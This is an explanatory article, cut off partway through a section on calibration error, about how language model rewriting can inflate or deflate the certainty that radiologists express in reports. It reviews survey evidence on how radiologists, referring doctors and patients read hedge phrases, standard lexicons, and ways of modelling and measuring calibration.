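# Does language model rewriting change the uncertainty that experts intended to convey?

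## Expressed certainty and what it means to change it

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Writers in medicine, science and law adjust it with words such as "may", "probably" and "suggests". Many of them, and many of their readers, now ask language models to make such texts smoother, shorter or simpler without changing the meaning. That meaning includes the degree of doubt, which is easy to lose because a sentence can keep all its facts and still sound surer than its author was.

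Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give a real example. A chest X-ray report notes increased empty space behind the breastbone and offers chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways, as one possible explanation among others. When Qwen3 (8B), a small open model, paraphrased the passage, it kept the observation but attributed the space to COPD outright. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating COPD too early. The report came from a collection that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, which contains 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients at one Boston hospital.

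Certainty distortion is a change in expressed certainty during a rewrite meant to preserve meaning. Inflation raises the expressed certainty, as in the COPD case, and deflation lowers it. Belem and colleagues found one or the other in 12.5% to 38.3% of rewritten radiology sentences, depending on the model and the task.

### The radiology report and its readers

A radiology report is the formal document in which a radiologist, a doctor who specializes in reading medical images, commits to an interpretation of one examination. These reports are almost as old as the X-ray. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, describes a letter from May 1896 in which a New York doctor told a colleague what an abdominal X-ray showed, and finds that prose reports today have much the same structure.

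The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests a format in which the findings section, in the body of the report, describes what the images show, and the impression, at the end, states the radiologist's conclusions. For example, the findings might describe a hazy patch in the right lower lung, and the impression would give the radiologist's view of what it is. The College asks for a specific diagnosis when possible, a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could account for the findings) when appropriate, and a suggestion of further studies where these would clarify or confirm the impression. It also asks radiologists to name, in the body of the report, anything that made the examination less reliable. Radiologists following this format can therefore express doubt in several ways, only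 some of which look like hedging.

Brady insists that the report is an opinion, based on the information available to the radiologist at the time, which may be incomplete, and that many reports are better taken as an invitation to discuss the findings than as a verdict. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) similarly describes the ideal report as one that offers either an opinion or an explanation of limitations, with suggestions for other tests when necessary.

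The first reader of a radiology report is the doctor who ordered the examination. *Decoding collaboration obstacles* surveyed 59 clinicians who work with neuroradiologists. Of these, 35 said that they routinely read the whole report and 23 that they concentrate on the impression or conclusion. If a hedge is dropped from the impression, the second group will probably never see it, even if the findings section still supports it. A French national survey, *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, found that doctors largely transfer report conclusions into their own records, either directly or after rewording them. Doctors were therefore routinely rewriting impressions before language models were used to do so. Brady points out that general practitioners depend on the wording more than hospital specialists do because they have fewer chances to discuss a case with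 the radiologist.

More recently, patients have also begun to read radiology reports. A US federal rule in force since April 2021 requires immediate release of imaging reports to patients through an online portal (*Patients' and Providers' Preferences and Perceptions for Imaging Information for Patients*). Before the rule, institutions delayed releasing results so that staff could coordinate care, according to *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* (Pollock, Tariq and colleagues, 2025). Patients now often open a report before any clinician has explained it, and *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* describes the resulting mismatch between these readers and a technical document written for the referring physician. *Patients' Understanding of Health Information in Online Medical Records and Patient Portals* cites a large survey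 in which 40% of patients looked for more information after seeing their results. A model that rewrites the report in plain language meets a clear need.

### How a text marks certainty

A hedge phrase is wording that signals less than full certainty. The most familiar hedges are modal verbs ("may", "might", "could") and adverbs or adjectives of likelihood ("probably", "possible"). Other verbs can also hedge, though less visibly. For example, "The opacity suggests pneumonia" allows for other causes, and changing "suggests" to "confirms" rules them out.

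In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) broadly divide expressions of certainty into weakeners and strengtheners. Weakeners include approximators such as "somewhat", which blur the content of a claim, and plausibility shields such as "I think", which lower the speaker's commitment to it. Strengtheners include boosters such as "undoubtedly" and factive verbs such as "realizes", which are easier to overlook. "She realizes the mass is benign" presupposes that the mass is benign, even without a word like "certainly", whereas "She believes the mass is benign" leaves open whether it is. Attributing a claim to a source can also strengthen or weaken it. "According to" a named authority may add weight, while "I heard" signals less commitment.

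Clinical text also expresses uncertainty in forms that a list of hedges would miss. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) count statements of incomplete evidence and recommendations for follow-up testing as expressions of uncertainty. "Rule out pneumonia" leaves open whether the patient has pneumonia, and in clinical notes a question mark alone can do the same. One of their example sentences, about a scan for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung), signals doubt more than once. It reports that poorly timed contrast dye limited the evaluation, that no large central defect is visible, and that an embolism "cannot be excluded". Du and colleagues call "cannot be excluded" and "pulmonary embolism" a cue-target pair, which is a hedge or negation together with the diagnosis it qualifies. Pairing matters because one report may express certainty about the heart and doubt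 about the lungs, and a single score for the whole document would not distinguish them.

*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which earlier annotators had marked 14,049 findings. Of these, 2,066 were tentative, about one in seven. The most common hedge was "or", with 373 occurrences, ahead of "likely" (239), "may" (215), "suggesting" (74) and "cannot be excluded" (71). Cutting "atelectasis or pneumonia" to a single diagnosis removes the uncertainty about which is present, but an editor may not recognize the phrase as a hedge because it looks like a plain list of two diagnoses.

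A rewrite can change a hedge without changing the certainty it conveys. *ReEvalMed* (2025), which tries to align the scoring of medical reports with clinical judgment, treats "may be" and "appears to be" as interchangeable because both convey doubt and neither alters the diagnosis or the next step. The same hedge can also convey different degrees of certainty, as Rabaey and colleagues point out by comparing "probably pneumonia" with "probably pneumonia given patient history." Comparing lists of hedge words before and after a rewrite would therefore raise false alarms and miss real shifts. Studies also differ on which shifts count. *ReEvalMed* judges a change by whether a clinician would act differently, whereas Belem and colleagues ask which text sounds surer, so a small shift can matter under the second standard but not the first.

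### Truth, calibration and expressed certainty

Three properties of a statement are easy to run together here.

Truth depends on the world. "This patient has pneumonia" is true if the patient has pneumonia, however the radiologist came to write it.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated claims are true. MIT News uses the standard example of a weather app that predicts an 83 percent chance of rain. The app is well calibrated if it rains on about 83 percent of the days for which it makes that prediction. The calibration of a forecaster or a radiologist can be judged only over many cases, not from a single forecast or report.

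Expressed certainty is how sure a statement sounds from its wording. Belem and colleagues contrast writers who say "there is evidence to suggest that X may cause Y" with writers who "conclude that X causes Y". Readers can tell that the second statement sounds surer without knowing what X and Y are.

A hypothetical example shows how the three differ. Suppose a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia" about 100 patients, meaning a chance of roughly 30% each time, and is well calibrated, so 30 of them turn out to have it. A model then rewrites all 100 reports and drops "possible". Thirty of the new sentences are true and 70 are false, but all 100 inflate her certainty by the same amount. Someone who checked the rewrites only against the final diagnoses would miss the inflation in the 30 true ones. The change matters for patients because, as Du and colleagues note, a "possible" diagnosis may call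 for more imaging, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment.

When a radiologist hedges too much, a blunt rewrite can make the report more accurate by luck. If 95 of the 100 patients had pneumonia, for example, the rewrite would be closer to the facts than the original, even though the model had not seen the X-ray. But a reader who asked for a paraphrase wanted to know what the radiologist thought. A rewrite should therefore have faithful uncertainty, which means that the certainty a text expresses matches the certainty it is supposed to report. That is the writer's certainty in a rewrite, and the model's when it answers a question itself.

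Belem and colleagues put the comparison in a formula. Let *c*(*x*) be the expressed certainty of a text *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a source text *x*ₒ and a model's version *x*ₘ, the difference is

δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ).

A difference of zero means that the rewrite preserved the certainty, a positive difference means inflation, and a negative difference means deflation. The difference does not depend on the actual state of the patient's lungs. Nobody can measure *c* directly from a text, so the team estimates the difference with a model judge, a language model that decides which of two texts sounds more certain.

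### What each kind of rewriting gives a model reason to cut

Even a request only to correct and smooth a text may change the certainty it expresses, because hedges are a standard target of style advice, in radiology as elsewhere. Brady lists "apparent", "possible" and "suspected" among the words that make a report less certain and often less useful, and he quotes the maxim "Get off the fence or explain why you are on it". A radiologist who takes this advice can go back to the image and decide whether the doubt was warranted, but a model given only the sentence cannot determine whether a hedge is a nervous habit or reflects a considered estimate, such as a 30% probability.

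Paraphrasing can change expressed certainty because it replaces words with near-synonyms, which do not always match in strength. Repeating "may represent" word for word would often be the faithful choice, but a request for new wording discourages that. In their prompt for scientific sentences, Belem and colleagues told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source. Their prompt for single radiology sentences had no such ban, but the wording still drifted. Over repeated paraphrases, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs) became "may be present", a seemingly harmless change, and then "are present".

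Summaries also have to be short. Du and colleagues study the handoff summary, a concise note for the clinician who takes over a patient's care, because writing one forces a model to compress and reorganize. Hedges are easy to drop when shortening a text, since the sentence usually remains grammatical and still names the diagnosis without them. In Belem and colleagues' study of scientific sentences, shorter outputs were more likely to inflate certainty, but distortion persisted among rewrites that differed from the source by at most one word, so shortening is not the whole explanation.

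In a plain-language version for patients, the hedges themselves may be jargon. Phrases such as "cannot exclude" and "concerning for" are conventions between doctors, so a model instructed to avoid technical terms has good reason to replace them, and to do so it must estimate how strong each one is. In an example from Belem and colleagues, an area "concerning for pneumonia" became one "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia", which their model judge rated as clearly more certain. Although the prompt had asked the model to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation, the model may well have interpreted "concerning for" as meaning a strong likelihood, as some human readers would.

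### From the expert's probability to the reader's

A radiologist's judgment reaches a reader by way of four links:

the expert's probability → the phrase → the rewrite → the reader's probability

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% and writes "may represent pneumonia". A model changes this to "suggests pneumonia", and the patient concludes that the chance is 70%. We cannot tell from these two numbers how much of the 40-point increase came from the rewrite. The rewrite may account for most of it, or the patient might have read the radiologist's own words as 60%, since people disagree widely about what hedge phrases mean.

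Words for certainty are imprecise even before a model rewrites them. A researcher quoted by MIT News says that a person who calls an event "likely" is not necessarily thinking of an exact figure such as 75 percent, and the researcher's team treats each phrase as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A rewrite cannot add precision that the original phrase lacked, but it can stay within that phrase's range, for example by not changing "cannot be excluded" to "likely".

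Intermediaries already stand between an expert's wording and its reader. In American breast imaging, the law requires written results for patients, and clerical staff typically send them as standardized letters. Patients then take their questions to a family doctor, who usually answers from the written report without looking at the images. Brady warns that information can become distorted as it passes through such third parties. A language model is in much the same position, but it can rewrite every report a hospital produces, so any tendency to make wording more certain would affect all of them.

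Readers' interpretations also complicate the idea of a faithful rewrite. A patient may take "cannot exclude a fracture" to mean that the bone is probably broken, when the radiologist meant a remote chance. A plain-language version that says "a fracture is unlikely, but this X-ray cannot rule it out" might bring the patient much closer to the radiologist's probability, but someone who compared only the two texts could record it as a distortion.

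## What radiologists mean by hedge phrases and what readers understand

Radiologists often indicate how certain they are. At one academic medical center, 43% of reports from 2016 (159,151 of 370,881) contained at least one stock phrase for diagnostic certainty, as did 68% of CT reports. Some of these phrases, such as "diagnostic of" and "represents", are not hedges, but firm phrases seem to be rare. Of the 5,598 abdominal reports studied in *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, 2,071 had a certainty phrase in the impression. Only 119 of those impressions contained "diagnostic of", "represents" or "unlikely", the three phrases whose strength radiologists and other doctors agree on most. The most common phrases were "likely" and "may represent".

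A model that rewrites a radiology report can preserve the strength of "likely" only if the word has a fairly stable strength. Researchers have used surveys to test this for more than twenty years, and their results depend a good deal on how they ask the question.

### Choosing a phrase

Of 239 radiologists at a tertiary academic hospital, 142 answered an anonymous survey that asked which of sixteen common phrases they preferred for each of six levels of certainty. The most common choices were "consistent with" for "100% confident" (64 radiologists), "highly suggestive of" for a very high likelihood (66), "most likely" for a high one (44), "may represent" for an intermediate one (72), "unlikely" for a low one (67) and "very unlikely" for a very low one (57). Only "may represent" was chosen by more than half of the respondents (51%).

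Krippendorff's alpha summarizes this kind of agreement among many raters. It compares the disagreement actually observed, *D*ₒ, with the disagreement that would arise if the same answers were shuffled at random, *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The radiologists' alpha was 0.217, so they disagreed about 78% as much as would be expected by chance.

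This is poor agreement on which phrase to use, but radiologists can still agree on what a phrase means. In *How certain are radiologists*, Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues gave 107 radiologists at a large teaching hospital a list of 26 terms and asked how probable each term made a diagnosis, on a scale from 1 (below 10%) to 5 (above 90%). The 54 who answered were fairly consistent, with a standard deviation of roughly half a step for most terms. Ten terms had means near the top of the scale, including "consistent with" (4.60), "in keeping with" (4.60) and "compatible with" (4.44), so radiologists who prefer different phrases from this group still mean much the same thing.

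Judging by these scores, replacing one phrase on the top step of the scale with another should change little, at least for a radiologist. Adding or removing an intensifier matters much more. "Suspicious" scored 3.84 and "highly suspicious" 4.81, so an editor who cuts "highly" lowers the expressed certainty by almost a full step. Similarly, "likely" scored 3.67 and "most likely" 4.49.

The survey results also cast doubt on a rating by Belem and colleagues' model judge, which counted changing "concerning for pneumonia" to "a strong likelihood of pneumonia" as inflation. The radiologists surveyed gave "concerning" a mean of 3.74, close to the step for 75%, so many of them might have accepted the rewrite.

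The radiologists disagreed most about "not excluded". Their ratings of it had a standard deviation of 0.74, the largest for any of the 26 terms, and a mean of 1.56, between the steps for "below 10%" and "about 25%". Some radiologists apparently use the phrase for a remote chance and others for a possibility worth pursuing.

The same person can interpret a hedge phrase differently from one week to the next. In an experiment published in 2000, three radiologists, three rheumatologists and five orthopedic surgeons marked on a line the probability they attached to each of 18 expressions from radiology reports, on four occasions at least a week apart. For many of the expressions, the marks varied considerably between people and between sessions for the same person. The most consistent expressions were "absent", "excludes", "unlikely", "probable", "certain" and "definite". It would be unreasonable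 to hold a rewrite to a stricter standard than readers' own consistency, which is one reason to model a phrase as a spread of probabilities, as in MIT News' *New method assesses and improves reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports*, where "may represent" covers a broad range centered on 50%.

### What referring doctors understand

In 2003, Khorasani and colleagues asked doctors to rank 15 common phrases from most to least certain. Radiologists and referring physicians agreed poorly on the order, and the radiologists agreed most with one another on "diagnostic of" and "unlikely". Lakhani and colleagues object that people cannot rank a list that long consistently, so some of the disagreement may come from the task.

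Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, repeated the exercise with a shorter list at a Brazilian cancer center. They asked 56 radiologists and 50 other physicians to rate ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favor). Agreement was again poor, with kappa values between 0.10 and 0.35 (kappa, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). The two groups' averages were close for most terms. "Consistent", for example, averaged 9.00 among radiologists and 8.65 among the others. But individual answers varied widely, with radiologists' ratings of "compatible" ranging from 1 to 10. A few radiologists may have read the scale backwards, since they are unlikely to use "compatible with cancer" as the strongest way to deny cancer.

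In their results, radiologists put "suspicious" (8.20) well above "possible" (6.93), but the other physicians put "possible" (7.79) slightly above "suspicious" (7.44). Changing "suspicious for metastasis" to "possible metastasis" would therefore clearly lower the certainty for the radiologists who write the reports, but not for the average doctor who receives them. The physicians presumably answered in Portuguese, so the ordering may not carry over to English.

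Other surveys seem much more reassuring. Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, asked the radiologists and emergency physicians at their institution to match 18 phrases with one of five probabilities, from below 10% to above 90%. Thirty-two radiologists and 42 emergency physicians replied. The two groups differed significantly on only one phrase, "compatible with", which radiologists took to mean a higher probability. Grant and colleagues conclude that the two departments largely agree on what these phrases mean.

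That conclusion leaves out differences between individuals. In a larger survey, *Multicenter survey clarifying phrases in emergency radiology reports* (2022), radiologists and emergency physicians at seven academic centers and radiologists from a national email group assigned a percentage to each phrase. The groups' averages were again close, and "compatible with" was again an exception. Within each group, however, individual answers varied so widely that the researchers advised doctors to define such phrases or avoid them.

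Both results can be true because group averages can match even when individuals disagree. Suppose half the radiologists and half the emergency physicians think a phrase means 30%, and everyone else thinks it means 70%. The two groups' averages would be identical. But a report goes from one radiologist to one emergency physician, and in half of such pairs the two would be 40 percentage points apart. The spread among individuals therefore matters more for predicting what a particular reader will understand, and it is large in every survey that reports it for doctors across departments. Finding no significant difference among 74 respondents is also weak evidence that no difference exists.

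Some of the disputed terms are common. Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013), in *Radiology Reports*, collected answers from 33 radiologists and 67 non-radiologists, including medical students. Most people in both groups chose the same percentage range on 26 of 36 questions. The disputed terms in the other ten included "probable", "suggestive of", "evidence of" and even "normal".

When the groups differ, radiologists usually interpret a phrase as stronger than other doctors do. Diagnostic Imaging's *How is terminology between radiologists and primary care providers interpreted?* describes a survey about ten ways of reporting metastatic disease (cancer that has spread). Radiologists assigned a higher likelihood to five of the phrases, including "suspicious for" and "consistent with", than primary care physicians did. Both groups often gave "cannot exclude" and "may represent" the lowest likelihood,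 which the article reports as 0%, although the lowest answer available was 0% to 25%.

The diagnosis also affects how doctors read the phrase. A.J. Yun of Stanford University took the 11 most common modifiers from 250 consecutive chest X-ray reports and asked 20 radiologists and 20 internists what probability each conveyed, as a percentage, when the proposed diagnosis was heart failure or lung cancer. The same words conveyed a higher probability of heart failure than of cancer, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Communication emphasis churns lexicon polemics*. The doctors may have combined the strength of the phrase with their own sense of how common each condition is. If so, no single table that converts phrases to percentages would be right for every diagnosis.

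### What patients understand

*For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* (Ridley, 2016) describes a similar survey of patients and radiologists by Marina Mityul and colleagues at the Mallinckrodt Institute of Radiology in St. Louis. Of those invited, 115 of 138 patients waiting for outpatient scans and 59 of 133 radiologists took part. For each of ten phrases about metastatic disease, they rated the likelihood of cancer using one of five bands: 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75%, 76–99% or 100%. Patients and radiologists differed significantly on eight of the ten phrases, all except "concerning for" and "may represent".

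The table sets these answers for four common hedges beside the results from other doctors.

| Phrase | Radiologists' mean score out of 5, Lakhani and colleagues | Radiologists' median band, Ridley | Patients' median band, Ridley | Primary care physicians, Diagnostic Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with" | 4.60 (nearest step: above 90%) | 76–99% | 51–75% | Lower than radiologists |
| "Suspicious for" | 3.84 (nearest step: about 75%) | 51–75% | 26–50% | Lower than radiologists |
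| "May represent" | 3.07 (nearest step: about 50%) | 26–50% | 51–75% | Often the lowest likelihood, as for radiologists |
| "Cannot exclude" | 1.56, worded "not excluded" (between below 10% and about 25%) | 26–50% | 26–50% | Often the lowest likelihood, as for radiologists |

Patients barely distinguished "consistent with" from "may represent", two phrases that radiologists consider far apart. On the numerical scale from 1 to 5, Ridley gives patients' intervals as 2.4 to 2.9 for "consistent with" and 2.4 to 2.8 for "may represent". For radiologists, the intervals are 3.9 to 4.2 and 2.3 to 2.6. Many patients will therefore not notice when a radiologist moves from "may represent" to "consistent with", although the message has changed a great deal. A model that made the same change when rewriting a report could seriously mislead the treating doctor while having little effect on a patient who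 reads the report alone.

Patients gave "probably metastatic disease" a median likelihood of 100%, the highest for any phrase and even above their rating of "diagnostic for metastatic disease". Radiologists put "probably" in the 76–99% band, the same as "consistent with". If a plain-language version replaced "consistent with metastatic disease" with "this is probably cancer that has spread", a radiologist who checked it would see no inflation, but on these figures the patient's estimate would jump from the 51–75% band to near certainty. The finding comes from one conference presentation and needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It does suggest that patients respond strongly to everyday words and discount jargon. If so, translation into plain language can make a diagnosis sound more certain to patients even when each word is well chosen.

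Two-thirds of the patients had completed college or gone further, so the survey says little about people with less schooling.

### Standard scales and the objections to them

If hedge phrases mean different things to different people, radiologists could agree on a few and define them. Panicek and Hricak (2016), in *How sure are you, doctor?*, describe a lexicon that they developed in 2009 for this purpose, at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It has five steps:

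| Term | Radiologist's certainty |
|---|---|
| Consistent with | Above 90% |
| Suspicious for, or probable | About 75% |
| Possible | About 50% |
| Less likely | About 25% |
| Unlikely | Below 10% |

The hospital prints the lexicon in every radiology report, so readers can look up what each phrase means. Panicek and Hricak argue that the lexicon reduces a confusingly large vocabulary and helps radiologists, referring doctors and patients understand one another. It would also help a language model, because it gives "suspicious for" a stated probability, but only if the person requesting the rewrite includes the lexicon with the impression.

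In the Brazilian survey, 43 of 50 referring physicians fully supported a standard lexicon, compared with 38 of 56 radiologists. Another 16 radiologists said they would use one where they found it plausible, and two rejected it. Silva and colleagues note, however, that Memorial Sloan Kettering introduced its lexicon gradually over five years and had to change the department's culture. Experienced radiologists there were less receptive, although Silva and colleagues found no such gap between trainees and specialists. Studies cited in *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* found that the use of certainty scales rose only modestly to moderately when other institutions left them voluntary.

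Some of the resistance is reasonable. A scale works well in breast imaging, where radiologists assign each mammogram a numbered category from a shared system called BI-RADS. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* acknowledges that it is difficult to put a probability on an imaging finding outside the few cancers that have such systems. A lexicon that turns every "possible" into "about 50%" may also convey precision that the radiologist didn't have.

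The middle steps of five-step scales cause the most trouble. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026) point out that doctors vary widely in how they interpret and group these steps. The researchers prefer three categories: negative (a likelihood below 10%), indeterminate (10–90%) and positive (above 90%). Using three categories should improve agreement, but it also puts a patient with a 20% chance of appendicitis in the same category as one with an 80% chance.

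Researchers also disagree about how to sort phrases into categories. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues counted "likely" appendicitis as a positive report and "probable" appendicitis as an indeterminate one, although the radiologists surveyed by Lakhani and colleagues gave "likely" and "probably" almost identical scores. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) puts "may represent" in the intermediate group but "may be" in the low one. Any measure of certainty distortion that uses a fixed list of phrases depends on choices like these. A rewrite from "may represent" to "may be" would count as deflation under the 2024 paper's list but as no change under a list that groups the two phrases together.

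### Probability, legal caution and tact

The surveys treat a hedge as a stand-in for a probability, and often it is one. Radiologists face considerable diagnostic uncertainty more often than not, according to *Communicating uncertainty in the radiology report* (2017). Their hedging also depends to some extent on how difficult the case is. In one set of mammography reports, uncertainty terms appeared in 4.3% of reports with a negative BI-RADS category, 11.0% of equivocal reports and 10.5% of positive ones. If radiologists hedged purely out of habit, these rates should have been about equal.

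Radiologists also hedge to protect themselves. In *The rules of actionable reporting*, McCoubrie (2026) distinguishes this from honest doubt by adopting an older definition of hedging as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". The Health Care Blog's *The Radiology Report* (2016) gives the example of a report stating that a small clot in the lung is "not entirely excluded with absolute certainty". Every doctor knows that no scan can exclude anything with absolute certainty, so the sentence conveys nothing about this patient. The radiologist uses it to hand legal responsibility back to the clinician. Jenny Hoang, quoted in Radiology Business' *What happens when radiologists hedge even when certain*, complains that radiologists write "likely" or "may represent" even for diagnoses they are sure of, out of inexperience, fear of liability or a belief that imaging is never definitive.

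McCoubrie cites evidence that hedging does not protect radiologists from liability, and *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* adds that ambiguous reports have more often led to mismanagement and delayed care.

Radiologists also hedge out of tact, though this motive is less studied in radiology. Silva and colleagues found that radiologists described a tumor's contact with neighboring organs more guardedly than referring physicians wanted. Just over half of the radiologists preferred to write that the tumor was in close contact "without unequivocal signs of anatomical invasion", while two-thirds of the referring physicians wanted a plain statement of whether there was a plane of separation. This kind of caution grows with the stakes, whatever the probability. For tumors touching blood vessels, Silva and colleagues attribute it partly to the consequences,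 because a firm statement that the vessel is involved can change the whole treatment.

Outside radiology, *Imprecision in medical communication* examines conversations between a hematologist and 61 seriously ill patients. The doctor used many more expressions of uncertainty than the patients did, and used evaluative words mostly to reassure. Spoken consultations differ greatly from written reports, but patients now read radiology reports too, and a radiologist who knows this may well soften the wording.

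Standard advice is for radiologists to soften their recommendations. McCoubrie passes on the suggestion that they write "suggest" or "may consider" when proposing a next step, so that the referring doctor keeps some freedom. The "may" in "may consider MRI" expresses deference, not the chance of disease. McCoubrie also reports that doctors follow recommendations more readily when they are worded in absolute terms. A model that changes "may consider MRI" to "MRI is recommended" makes the advice stronger without changing the certainty of any diagnosis.

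### Telling doubt from habit

Counting hedge words cannot separate these motives. An algorithm searched 642,569 impressions by 171 radiologists at a single institution for a published set of uncertainty terms, and two radiologists judged whether each impression in a sample was uncertain or hedging. The algorithm agreed with one reader 91% of the time and with the other 84%. The second reader considered about a third of the flagged impressions neither uncertain nor hedging. Use of the terms varied substantially between radiologists, and neither years of experience nor the mix of scan types explained the variation. Personal style probably explains part of it, so "possible" may express more doubt in one radiologist's reports than in another's.

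A careful human reader can infer the intended certainty somewhat better from the whole report than from the impression alone. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues studied 983 CT reports on suspected appendicitis, of which 152 (15.5%) had an indeterminate impression. Two radiologists reread those 152 reports in full, without looking at the images, and tried to infer how certain the original radiologist had been. They reclassified 33 as negative and none as positive, leaving 119 (12%) indeterminate. In one report, the impression stated that appendicitis "cannot be excluded", but the rereaders concluded that the original radiologist had meant a normal appendix. Only one of the 33 patients had appendicitis.

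The two rereaders agreed substantially (kappa 0.71), so they were not guessing. A language model that sees the findings as well as the impression might infer, as they did, that the radiologist who wrote "cannot be excluded" thought appendicitis very unlikely. It is harder to settle whether the model should rewrite the sentence on that basis. For this patient, "the appendix looks normal" may be closer to the radiologist's real opinion, but the radiologist chose not to write it and may have had a reason that isn't in the text.

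### Teaching radiologists to hedge less

Hospitals can train radiologists to use fewer hedge phrases, so that readers have fewer to interpret. Zafar and colleagues tried this at Aga Khan University Hospital in Karachi, with teaching sessions on certainty phrases and good reporting practice in February 2022 and September 2023. They counted the certainty phrases in 40 reports from before the first session, 50 from a month after it and 50 from a month after the second.

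| | Before training | After first session | After second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Certainty phrases | 82 | 47 | 57 |
| High-probability phrases | 23 | 19 | 26 |
| Intermediate-probability phrases | 52 | 26 | 28 |
| Low-probability phrases | 7 | 2 | 3 |

After the training, hedge phrases per report fell from about two to about one, and the share that expressed a high probability rose from 28% to 46%. Zafar and colleagues interpret this as improved diagnostic confidence. The study was small, had no control group, and compared different patients and different radiologists at each stage, so the training may not have caused the whole change. More importantly, nobody checked the reports against the patients' final diagnoses. The new reports convey the radiologists' opinions better if the earlier hedging was habit, but if it reflected real doubt, the training taught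 them to conceal it. Counting phrases can't distinguish between these two cases, and it couldn't if a language model had removed the hedges either.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) tell British radiologists to explain areas of uncertainty or rank the possible diagnoses, and to say which results from outside imaging could change the interpretation. They also advise against blanket phrases such as "clinical correlation advised". In the multicenter survey, emergency physicians found a similar phrase less useful than radiologists did. In the appendicitis study, that phrase appeared in a third of the reports that remained indeterminate after rereading but in fewer than 1% of the positive ones. Radiologists seem to use it when they are unsure, without telling the reader what they are unsure about.

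McCoubrie's review, which is one radiologist's synthesis and not an official guideline, considers several ways to express doubt constructively. He notes that standard lexicons are not widely used, graded systems like BI-RADS cover few conditions, and hospital meetings can discuss only so many cases. He prefers that radiologists explain their doubt in the conclusion in ordinary prose, much as they would when talking to the referring doctor, and invite a discussion where that would help. For instance, a radiologist might write, "The appendix is slightly wide, but the fat around it looks normal, so I think appendicitis is unlikely." This is longer than "appendicitis cannot be excluded", so there is more to cut when a summary has to be short. But if the rewrite keeps the reasons, a reader can use them to judge how sure the radiologist was, even if "unlikely" is changed to another word.

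## How well hedge phrases match what patients turn out to have

A hedge phrase can have an agreed meaning and still not match how often patients have the condition. If every radiologist took "likely" to mean 75%, but only half of the patients with "likely pneumonia" had it, the word would be clear but badly calibrated. To check calibration, researchers need a more accurate test of what each patient had, such as a CT scan, an operation or a pathologist's examination of the tissue.

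The simplest check is to count how often diagnoses hedged with a given phrase were correct, but this often leaves few cases per phrase. *Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms*, a study of lymph node samples from dogs and cats, found that 13 of 15 diagnoses hedged with "possible" were correct, compared with 33 of 43 for "probable" and 2 of 7 for "cannot rule out". "Possible" diagnoses were correct slightly more often than "probable" ones, but with so few cases, only "cannot rule out" differed significantly from the other terms.

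### Modeling a phrase as a curve

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that pools reports that use different phrases. Earlier work usually gave each phrase a single number, such as 90% for "high confidence". A single number ignores the variation found in the surveys, and it cannot distinguish "exactly equal probability" from "maybe", which is also centered on about 50% but is much vaguer.

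The team therefore represents each phrase by a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The height of the curve at a probability *p* is

*f*(*p*) = *p*^(α−1) (1 − *p*)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where α and β set the shape and B(α, β) is a constant that makes the area under the curve equal 1. The mean is α/(α + β), and the curve becomes narrower as α + β grows. For example, the team suggests Beta(2, 2) for "maybe", a symmetrical hump around 50%. On Wang and colleagues' 2025 poster for the same work, "likely" is Beta(4, 1), which has a mean of 80% and rises all the way to 100%.

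For radiology, the team fitted the curves to survey answers by the method of moments. This means calculating the mean *m* and variance *v* of the answers for a phrase and choosing the Beta distribution that has the same two values:

α = *mk* and β = (1 − *m*)*k*, where *k* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1.

Answers with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05 give *k* = 4, and therefore Beta(2, 2).

The answers came from the survey in which 142 radiologists chose phrases for different levels of certainty. Of these radiologists, 4.9% chose "possibly" for the 0–5% range, 17.6% for 10–25%, 16.9% for 25–75% and 0.7% for 75–90%. These shares add up to only 40%, presumably because most radiologists preferred other phrases at every level. The curves therefore show which words radiologists say they would choose, which may differ from the words they use when dictating.

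One curve per phrase also leaves out the rest of the sentence, which can change how certain the phrase sounds. Rabaey and colleagues account for this by having language models compare whole sentences in pairs.

### Expected calibration error

Let *S* be the probability that a radiologist states, and let *Y* be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between *S* and E(*Y* | *S*), the share of patients given that probability who have the disease:

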